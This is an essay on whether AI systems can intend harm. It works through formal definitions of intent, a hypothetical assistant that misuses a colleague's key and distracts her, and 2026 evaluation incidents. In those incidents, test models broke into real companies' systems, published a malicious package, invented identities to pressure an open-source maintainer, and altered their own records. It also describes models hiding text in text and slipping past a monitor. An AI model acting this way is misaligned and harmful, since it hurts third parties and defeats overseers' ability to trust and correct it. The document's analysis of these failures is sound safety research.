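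A version of double effect that depends on whether the harm actually produced the benefit suits machines, because one can often trace how a benefit arose without settling what the machine intended. But it has to deal with one of Thomson's examples, in which a pilot bombs a factory and a hospital, and the enemy surrenders because of the deaths of children in the hospital, not the loss of the factory. Thomson thought this could hardly show that the bombing was impermissible, and many defenders of double effect would agree with her if the pilot really was aiming at the factory.

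### Two acts with the same effects

McMahan compares two cases. In the first, it starts to rain, and you ask your wealthy uncle to run out and close your car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike him. You ignore the risk, and lightning kills him. Your carelessness is almost innocent, because ignoring so small a risk is reasonable. In the second, you stand to inherit his fortune, and you send him out hoping that lightning will strike him, because you think such a safe attempt is worth making.

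McMahan thinks that the intention behind sending an uncle out to close some windows "seems entirely to transform the morality of the action". Quinn's version of double effect cannot support that conclusion, because it holds that a bad intention strengthens a right the victim already has, and the request violates no right. On Thomson's view, you may send him out whether or not you intend him harm, but if you do intend it, you are gravely at fault for sending him.

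The case of Dana's key is different because both acts are wrong. One assistant should have checked whose key it was and did not, while another knew it was Dana's. Both use the key at the same minute and lose the same files. Thomson and Scanlon can say that neither was permitted to use it, because the account was Dana's and she had not agreed. The assistant that knew is more at fault. But if the facts alone decide what is permitted, an assistant that had every reason to think the key was shared also acted impermissibly, although nobody should blame it. And if Dana had meant the key for everyone, an assistant that wrongly believed it was private would have been permitted to use it, just as Alfred may give his wife the cure. Her employer would still have good reason to worry about that assistant.

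Defenders of double effect want to say that the assistant that knew did Dana a further wrong. They can't base this on the lost files, because neither assistant needed her to lose them. They have to argue that using her account against her known wishes is itself a wrong, as FitzPatrick's standard would suggest, and that it takes more to justify than doing so by oversight. In an emergency, though, knowledge can count in an agent's favour. An assistant that knows the key is private can weigh Dana's interests against the patients' and tell her afterwards, whereas the careless one would use the key without realising there was anything to weigh.

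The Friday list divides the two sides more sharply. Suppose one assistant batches forty requests to be tidy, without considering whether Dana will read them, and another sends the same forty in the same order so that she will miss the deletion. In either case she approves the list and loses the same files. For Quinn and Tadros, only the second assistant uses her, since the first one's purpose would have been served just as well if she had read every line. Thomson and Scanlon can answer that both assistants did wrong, because nobody should put a deletion in a list that people are likely to skim. That answer works as long as the risk is substantial. But if Dana nearly always reads her lists and this Friday was a one-in-a-thousand exception, the tidy assistant was entitled to send the list, and Thomson and Scanlon seem committed to saying that the other assistant was too.

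## Whether an AI system can intend anything, and how to test it

The two assistants that sent Dana the Friday list did the same thing for different purposes. That difference matters only if a machine can have a purpose, and Dana's employer can act on it only if someone can find out what the purpose was. Several groups of computer scientists have approached both problems by looking at how a system's choices depend on the outcomes it expects. Intent ascribed on this basis is functional intent, which involves no claim that the system is conscious.

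### The intentional stance

Someone playing chess against a computer usually predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. They can expect it to take an undefended queen without reading its code. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he thought that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts really has beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a more exact version from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view even Véliz's zombies have intentions, because they behave just as people do.

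Critics object that people take the stance far too easily. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), humans instinctively attribute minds to anything that can hold a conversation, and inside a language model "there are no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious and finds no strong evidence of genuine intentionality. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words really are about things, because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if that is right, the model may not be using the mapping intentionally, so the argument would not show whether the model has a mind.

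*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) shows that a model can write a plausible paragraph while choosing every word so that it also encodes an unrelated text. A reader may mistake the paragraph for a considered opinion, although its wording served another purpose.

This is a good reason not to infer an aim from one well-written message. Inferring an aim from choices is safer, because an observer can change the circumstances and see whether the choices change too. The critics are right that functional intent leaves out experience. If malice requires feeling something, as Véliz holds, an assistant could meet every definition of intent below and still not be malicious.

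### One belief behind many answers

An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, so it matters whether a language model has anything steady enough to call a belief. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions whose answers all depended on the same unknown fact. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

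They then supposed that a single number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. This number stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*), and α and β are constants for each question. If a model's answers have no coherent belief behind them, no single number will predict them.

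For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder estimated a single number, *z*, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Their predictions put roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons in the right order, and stayed accurate for styles of question and fields they had not used to fit the formula. Both kinds of prediction were much less accurate for weaker models.

One could question Dana's assistant in the same way, asking how likely Dana would be to agree to its use of the key, or whether it would print the key in a report to the whole office. If a single degree of belief that the key was private predicted all its answers, "it knew the key was private" would be more than a figure of speech. But situations in an office are less clear-cut than yes-or-no problems, and the assistant could know the key was private without intending anything.

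### Two formal definitions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by a set of causal models of how the world might work, the probability the agent assigns to each, and a utility function that scores the possible results. The agent intends an *action* it performs if it could have done something else and expects no alternative to yield more utility.

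Intending an *outcome* takes more. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of action *a*. Write EU(*a*′; *O* as under *a*) for the expected utility of a different action *a*′, on the supposition that the variables *O* still take the values that *a* would have given them. The definition also needs a reference set, REF(*a*), of other actions to compare with *a*. An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if and only if some set *O*′ that includes *O* meets two conditions:

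1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; *O*′ as under *a*) for the best *a*′ in REF(*a*).
2. No smaller set taken from *O*′ meets condition 1.

In other words, once the agent has what it wanted from *O*′, some other action is at least as good, so it has no further reason to do *a*. The definition uses the larger set because an agent may have several aims. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill two people and would gain 50 units of utility from each death. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other. He loses his motive only if both were going to die anyway. Under the second condition, the death of a bystander he does not care about does not count as intended.

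An agent can intend to affect something without intending what actually happens. A surgeon who performs a risky lung cancer operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of *O* only if it intends to affect *O*, thinks the action could produce that value, and does not expect any other value the action could produce to be better.

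*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from a simpler version of the same idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided the other action were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the payment were certain anyway, so he intends to cause the payment. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if its loss were certain anyway.

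Their full definition adds settings, meaning the different ways in which chance might fall out. An agent that does *a* intends to cause outcomes *o* in setting *e* if:

1. There is a set of outcomes *y* that includes *o*, and a set of settings *w* that includes *e*, such that *y* comes about in *w*.
2. Some other action would be just as good as *a* if it were guaranteed to cause *y* in *w* as well.
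3. No smaller *y* or *w* would be enough to make it so.

The formal statement uses policies (rules for what to do in each situation) instead of single actions, and its central inequality has the same form as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

The two definitions give different results for lucky outcomes. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommendation program whose goal is to keep a user watching. The best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the program cannot bring about. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to watch only in the case where the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues prove that under their own definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence.

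### Dana's key in numbers

Suppose that finishing the data job is worth 10 to Dana's assistant and that it values nothing else. If it asks Dana for access, she says yes with probability 0.4, so asking is worth 4. If it uses her key quietly, the job finishes as long as she does not notice. The probability of that is 0.5, so quiet use is worth 5. Distracting her with messages while it uses the key takes effort, which subtracts 1, but raises the probability that she does not notice to 0.9. This option is worth 9 − 1 = 8, the most of the three, so the assistant distracts her.

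To find out what it intended, guarantee an outcome and see whether the best choice changes.

| Option | As things are | If Dana were certain not to notice | If Dana were certain to lose her files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask her | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Use the key quietly | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Use the key and distract her | 8 | 9 | 8 |

If her inattention were guaranteed, the assistant would have no reason to distract her, because quiet use scores 10 and distraction scores 9. This shows that it intended her not to notice. If her loss were guaranteed, the assistant would act the same way because it gives her files no weight, so it did not intend the harm.

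Strictly, both definitions hold an outcome fixed as the chosen action would have left it, and distraction leaves Dana unaware with a probability of only 0.9. Quiet use is then worth 9, which is still more than the 8 that the assistant expects from distracting her. Under Ward and colleagues' settings, the assistant intentionally causes her inattention only in the four cases in ten where the messages make the difference. In half of all cases Dana would not have noticed anyway, and in a tenth she notices despite the messages.

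The result is different for an assistant that wanted Dana harmed. Suppose that her loss is worth 10 to it, that the finished job is worth nothing, and that she loses her files whenever it uses the key unnoticed. It would again choose to distract her, for a payoff of 8. But if she had the same 0.9 probability of losing her files whatever it did, it would do nothing and get 9, so it intended the harm.

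The first assistant is not malicious on the ill-will view, because it did not aim to harm Dana. It is malicious, or close to it, on the knowing-use view, because it knew of her mistake and worked to keep her from correcting it. People who hold these two views could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the assistant is malicious, so measuring its aims more precisely would not settle their argument.

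### Side effects and found mistakes

Lawyers have long known that a person can escape this kind of definition by not caring. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a Law Commission example in which a man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die, and under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he does not intend their deaths. An English court can still convict him of murder, because he knew their deaths were virtually certain. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it roughly matches "knowledge" in the Model Penal Code.

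Ashton would count a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability is above some high threshold, given either that the action is taken or that it achieves its aim. The second probability matters if the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, since the passengers will certainly die if the plan works. Suppose that the data job overwrites some of Dana's files whenever the assistant finishes it with her key. Her loss then has a probability of 0.9 if the assistant distracts her and is certain if the plan works, so the assistant obliquely intends it. Ashton adds in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) that oblique intent should be easier to prove, because a court does not have to identify what the algorithm was aiming at.

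The definitions have a larger gap where the assistant merely finds a mistake. If it cannot distract Dana, the assistant uses the key quietly, for 5 against 4. Guaranteeing that she does not notice would only make quiet use better, so the assistant would not switch, and by either definition it did not intend her inattention. Nor did it intend her to leave the key in the folder, which she had done before it arrived. Ward and colleagues' result about influence rules that out in general. Their test can therefore detect an agent that induces a mistake, but not one that only exploits mistakes it finds.

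An experiment that made Dana certain to notice, rather than certain not to, would catch the second agent. Quiet use is worth more to the assistant than asking only while the chance that she does not notice is above 0.4, so in this experiment it would ask. An assistant that sincerely believed the key was for common use would have no reason to care whether she was watching. Sensitivity to being noticed is not proof of anything, since a considerate colleague might also avoid disturbing Dana while she is at her desk. But it is much closer than intent to what the knowing-use view objects to.

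### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

The result in the table also depends on comparing distraction with quiet use. If the reference set contains only the honest option, asking, then guaranteeing Dana's inattention does not change the result, because asking is still worth 4. The assistant then counts as intending only to finish the job. An investigator who compares an agent's conduct only with what it should have done can therefore miss the intention behind the worst part of that conduct.

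Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that what a person intends depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. They suggest including the default action among the alternatives, and sometimes the action that society regards as moral, but they accept that people may disagree about which model is right.

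The verdict on intent also depends on the choice of variables. In Loop, the trolley case in which hitting one man saves five, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get different answers depending on whether "the trolley hits him" and "he dies" are separate variables. If they are, the bystander intends the collision but not the death; if the model has a single variable for the death, she intends the death. This is the problem of closeness again, in mathematical form. Someone who treated "the job's output has replaced Dana's old files" as one variable would find that the assistant intended to replace her files, but someone who split it into two would not.

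### Tests on games and language models

Nobody can read a language model's utilities from its code, so Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition. A system intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did. They prove that this matches their main definition for systems that maximise expected utility however the environment changes, and that choose an action only when every alternative is strictly worse. They argue that some real systems come close enough to meeting these conditions.

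They first applied the definition to other researchers' experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of a program trained on that version, the program ignored it and ran on to the end. By the behavioural definition, the program had never intended to get the coin, although it had appeared to. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end when researchers put a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

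Ward and colleagues also held conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. When a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it replied that he should chew the aspirin. This change suggests that its first answer was intended to get him help. In another test, they gave it the goal of making the user say "banana", and it hinted at long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but carried on if he said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get him to say "monkey" first.

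In one test that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that he would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognized this from the start, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. If the second explanation is right, GPT-4's goals were not stable enough for the test, because the experimenters changed them while trying to change only what was guaranteed.

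These demonstrations used a handful of conversations, and Ward and colleagues counted any change in a reply's meaning as a change of policy. The same test on Dana's assistant would need many repetitions. The investigator could put her on leave, so that she cannot notice anything, and see whether the messages stop. But if the assistant learns that Dana is on leave, it also learns that she cannot answer questions, which is an innocent reason to stop asking them.

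### Judging intent after a collision

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, wanted a method for investigating harm that has already happened. They compare what an agent did with the best and worst things it could have done to bring the event about. If P is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and P<sub>max</sub> and P<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest probabilities under any reasonable policy, then

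intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>)

The denominator is the agent's scope of agency, or how much difference the agent could have made. The quotient and the scope of agency are each calculated at every moment before the event and then averaged. Only the quotient's average gives more weight to the moments when the agent had more influence.

In their simulation, a car hits a pedestrian on an icy road after a parked truck has blocked its view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so it could hardly have avoided the collision whatever it intended. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 versions of the scene, the quotient rose to about 0.84 and the scope of agency to about 0.5, which passed their thresholds for evidence of intent. A second driving program's quotient settled at about 0.53,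 and the result was still inconclusive after 100 versions. A third program's quotient was 0.14, which they count as evidence that it did not intend to hit anyone.

The method is good at separating bad luck from conduct that makes harm likely, but it cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect. Suppose again that the data job overwrites Dana's files, and that asking her first would give her time to make a backup. Distracting her gives a 0.9 chance of loss, the highest of any available action, and asking gives none. The quotient for her loss is therefore 1, even though the assistant is indifferent to it. A car designed only to arrive quickly might score badly for the same reason. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say the method gives only incomplete evidence of intent, partly because they do not know what the agent believes. Cano Córdoba's later thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), recommends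 the method for deciding responsibility when a system has caused harm that nobody intended.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Whether the assistant manipulated Dana depends on more than its intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four things that definitions of manipulation tend to rely on.

An AI system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. One can find incentives by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether any path runs from the system's actions, through the person's behaviour, to its reward. A video site rewarded for viewing time has an incentive to start people on a long series, because they may keep watching only to avoid feeling that they have wasted their time. But a system may never discover which behaviour its incentives favour, or may be unable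 to carry it out.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that attributing intent in this sense is not a claim about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. They are torn about whether a definition should require intent. There is no agreed way to measure it, but a definition without it would include a program that did something covert and harmful once, while trying actions at random.

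*Covertness* is how unaware a person is of what the system is trying to change about her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. If she knows and agrees, she has been persuaded, and if she knows and does not agree, she has been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative even when the victim can see what is going on. This objection seems right, though covertness is still a useful warning sign.

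*Harm* is the hardest to define, because it means that the person is worse off than she would otherwise have been, and someone has to decide what would otherwise have happened. People's opinions and tastes change even when no machine influences them. Some manipulation may also benefit its victim.

The assistant that distracts Dana has all four marks if she loses her files. The messages raise its chance of success, it sends them for that reason, she does not know why it sends them, and she ends up worse off than if it had asked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a more recent definition that does not include harm. Under that definition, an AI system manipulates a user if it covertly steers her beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. The messages would probably qualify even if Dana's files survived. The assistant that uses the key quietly does not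 manipulate her under either definition, because it does not try to change anything about her.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI system's intention to manipulate can derive from its designer's, as when a company builds an app to keep people scrolling. It concedes that this becomes complicated when a system acts independently of its designer. Nobody designed Dana's assistant to distract her, so it can't have derived an intention to do so from its designer.

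### Plans, habits and role-play

An assistant might send trivial questions without any plan, because sending them has gone well before. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a graded series of examples borrowed from research on animals. A stick insect deceives birds by its shape and cannot stop. An opossum plays dead by reflex when frightened. A dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe.

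The dog is the important case because its behaviour looks so much like the poker player's. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. Dana could test her assistant in the same way by mentioning an alarm that will tell her about any use of her key, however busy she is. An assistant with a plan should then give up on the questions and try something else, while one acting from habit should keep asking them.

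An elaborate habit can look like deliberate concealment. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and others in which a model summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. The model may have been concealing its bias, or it may have had a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities without any awareness of the monitor. The applicants are treated the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could tell.

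Role-play also makes it hard to test whether a model intends to deceive. Most models normally act as honest assistants, so researchers who want examples of deception often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. The model may then be trying to deceive someone, or it may have taken the scenario as an instruction to play a deceptive character. Prompts can also seem to change what a model believes, so a model that contradicts itself across conversations may be sincere in each.

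This makes laboratory evidence of bad intent harder to interpret than evidence from ordinary work. An actor who plays a thief on stage steals nothing, but if he stays in character on the bus home and takes someone's wallet, the owner has still lost it. Even if Dana's assistant were playing a ruthless office fixer, its messages would still have kept her from noticing the key, and it would still have stopped sending them once they were no longer needed. Under the functional definitions, it intended her inattention whatever role it was playing. The role matters more for predicting what the assistant will do in its next job, when it may be playing a different one.

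Asking the assistant why it did something is not much help. *AI and World Models* notes that a language model will deny being conscious if asked, and suspects that developers have trained models to give this answer. A trained answer is poor evidence even if it is true, and the same would apply if the assistant had been trained to say it meant no harm.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This is better evidence because an investigator can compare the reasoning with what the model then does. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought researchers could soundly use such reasoning to label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest, but that this might not stay true of future models. If the assistant writes "I need to keep Dana busy" and then sends her twelve questions, there is little doubt that it intended to keep her busy. If it writes nothing like that, it may have had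 no such plan, or it may have left the plan out of its written reasoning.

Researchers would therefore like to look inside the model. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on transcripts of a board game can learn to represent the state of the board, which counts against the claim that such a model has nothing like beliefs. But researchers need to test a detector for deceptive intent on examples already known to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough of these. A detector that recognises reflexive deception might miss planned deception, and labelling the examples correctly requires judging the model's beliefs and goals, which is what the detector is supposed to do.

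It is also unclear whose intention a test reveals. Smolin and Wilder distinguish the underlying model, a particular running copy with its own conversation so far, and a persona that the model has adopted. They let models reason for a while, split them into separate copies, and compared what the copies went on to believe. The models' beliefs changed appreciably as they reasoned, so a copy that has been working for hours may believe things that a fresh one does not. Dana's employer can learn a lot about what the assistant tends to do by running a hundred fresh copies through the same job, but none of them will be quite the same as the copy that used her key, which had first read a day's worth of office files.

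## What recorded cases show about knowledge and motive

Dana's assistant is hypothetical, so we can specify what it knows and wants. In 2026, real agents got into the systems of several organisations, and investigators could infer what the agents had known and wanted only from transcripts and experiments. Their conclusions differ from model to model, and Anthropic revised its conclusions about its own models within six weeks.

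### Three models on the open internet

The main record is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the machines were online, and neither company noticed. The affected organisations also seem to have made mistakes, since the models needed only basic weaknesses to get in.

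Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, accounted for four of the six runs. It had trouble reaching its fictional target and came across a real company with the same name. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

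Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that putting a malicious software package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was fake, or at least wrote as if it had, and published the package. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model went on to enter the database of a security company that it had not known existed.

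The third model, which Anthropic was testing for internal research, also mistook the real machines it found for part of the exercise and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company had no connection with the exercise and stopped without anyone telling it to.

In July Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. Strawson would have called this ignorance an excuse about the act. The excuse never applied very well to Opus 4.7, and it soon stopped applying to Mythos 5.

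### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own story

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) replaced that verdict in September. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed when its only evidence was the models' own statements. It now found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and it was most worried about Mythos 5.

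Researchers first tested whether the model could recognise the real internet. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies took 79 per cent of it as a sign of a real system. During the run, the model's output clearly identified the system as real in only about 1 per cent of steps. This difference is good evidence that the model was biased, but it is poor evidence of bad faith, because people who are already sure of something also interpret new facts to fit it.

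A second experiment is harder to explain by the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added clues that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. If believing in a simulation had made the attack seem acceptable, weakening that belief should have made the model attack less often.

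When researchers inserted a line stating outright that the model had reached the public internet, it always dropped its original plan, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Going ahead when harm is possible but stopping when it is certain is almost exactly what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness.

Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript of Mythos 5's run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. About 180 actions later the figure was roughly 15 per cent, and by the time the model published the package it was close to zero. A man who sets out with a parcel he suspects contains drugs is reckless, even if he has convinced himself by the end of the journey that it contains flour. By the same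 reasoning, it seems fair to judge Mythos 5 by what it recognised when it chose its plan.

The model admitted possible harm twice as often (27 against 13 per cent) when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, which also looks bad. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it took the admission back in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7 per cent.

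None of this proves that the model was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. A tool that puts a model's internal activity into words suggested "this is real" at 19 per cent of the steps where the model was calling its surroundings simulated. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and it relied heavily on language models to grade the answers, but its second verdict was less flattering than its first, which makes it easier to believe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

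### Assuming permission

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 at various points whether the company it attacked was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent of the time it also said it had permission to be there, reasoning that it could reach the company's site from the exercise and that the names matched. Anthropic had never told it which systems were in bounds. When researchers asked who exactly had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live systems, it conceded every time that it did not.

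Replays suggest that permission affected the model's behaviour more than whether the company was real. With nothing added, the model acted against the company in about 69 per cent of replays. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67 per cent). A notice on the company's system saying that access was not permitted would stop few burglars, but it cut the figure to 23 per cent, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A note from the operator forbidding access cut the figure to zero.

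The Model Penal Code considers the mental state for each element of an offence separately. On that approach, Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, but its state of mind about permission is less clear. When researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent that this was a real company unrelated to the exercise. Someone who breaks into a business knowing there is a one-in-four chance that it belongs to a stranger is reckless, which is the word Anthropic uses. But in replays the model raised the question of permission unprompted only 1.5 per cent of the time. If it had no such estimate in mind until someone asked, negligence is the better description. The choice of term doesn't change the harm to the company's users. In one run, the model downloaded all their email addresses and deleted an account.

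In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first review had missed. The incident took place in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally put its own target out of reach. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration, and it tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's systems and read one person's private details. It raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an outsider in only about 1 per cent of its written reasoning, and it never asked about permission there. Anthropic is less worried about this case, largely because the model tried to give up, and has not studied it as closely. An agent that keeps trying to quit is not bent on harm, but it can still be careless about whom it harms.

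### The model that stopped

In July Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the research model had stopped on its own. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later set of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120. If whatever kept it going through the first ten actions would also have kept it going through later ones, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

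The model seems to have stopped for the right reason. When researchers replaced the real company's name with a made-up one, it never stopped, and when they wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, it always did. Earlier in the run, it had also tested whether the internet was genuine before wrongly deciding that it was a complete replica. But it interpreted those tests rather conveniently, reading 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign of a real internet, while a separate copy read 66 per cent that way.

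The model's original target shut down partway through the run, leaving it nothing legitimate to attack. Researchers replayed the run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, it did so within four turns of finding its target gone. An agent breaking into systems for its own purposes would have had no reason to take that option. The model seems to have been trying to finish the task, or at least not to fail it.

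### The invented reviewers

The models in Anthropic's tests mostly found weaknesses that already existed, though the malicious package is a partial exception because it was bait. In another case that July, an agent targeted a person directly to cause the mistake it needed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August, covers 122 runs with seven models and records 19 unsanctioned actions, all in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives.

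In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

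This resembles the version of Dana's case in which the assistant distracts her, but it is more elaborate. The plan depended on the maintainer believing that independent people had vouched for the code, so the agent intended that false belief as a means to its end. Inventing reviewers has to be deliberate, whereas an agent can mistake a private key for a shared one through carelessness.

It is less clear whether the agent knew the maintainer was a real person. In August AISI described its own evidence as mixed. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 had wrongly assumed that the project belonged to the system it was supposed to break into. It later described the maintainers as part of the simulation, but treated other users in the same conversation as real people. In a number of runs, errors in the prompt also led the agent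 to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

### Two sets of replays

AISI and Anthropic both published experiments on the incident on 23 October, and their results at first seem to conflict. When Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When researchers edited the model's notes to warn that it might harm real people, the figure for Mythos 5 fell to 13 per cent. Once the attack was under way, however, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real, according to Infobae.

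AISI's researchers likewise told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Timing may explain the difference. AISI started the model off with a summary of what it had done so far, so the model may already have seen itself as committed. Anthropic found something similar in the earlier incident, where a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of cases when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

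The most damaging finding comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's experiments. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers either let the model carry on or asked it the question, so the copy that answered was not necessarily the copy that attacked. Both copies had the same information, but a question can make an agent consider something it had overlooked, as seems to have happened with Opus 4.7. The finding is therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 was in a position to know that attacking would harm real people, but weaker evidence that it had this in mind when it attacked.

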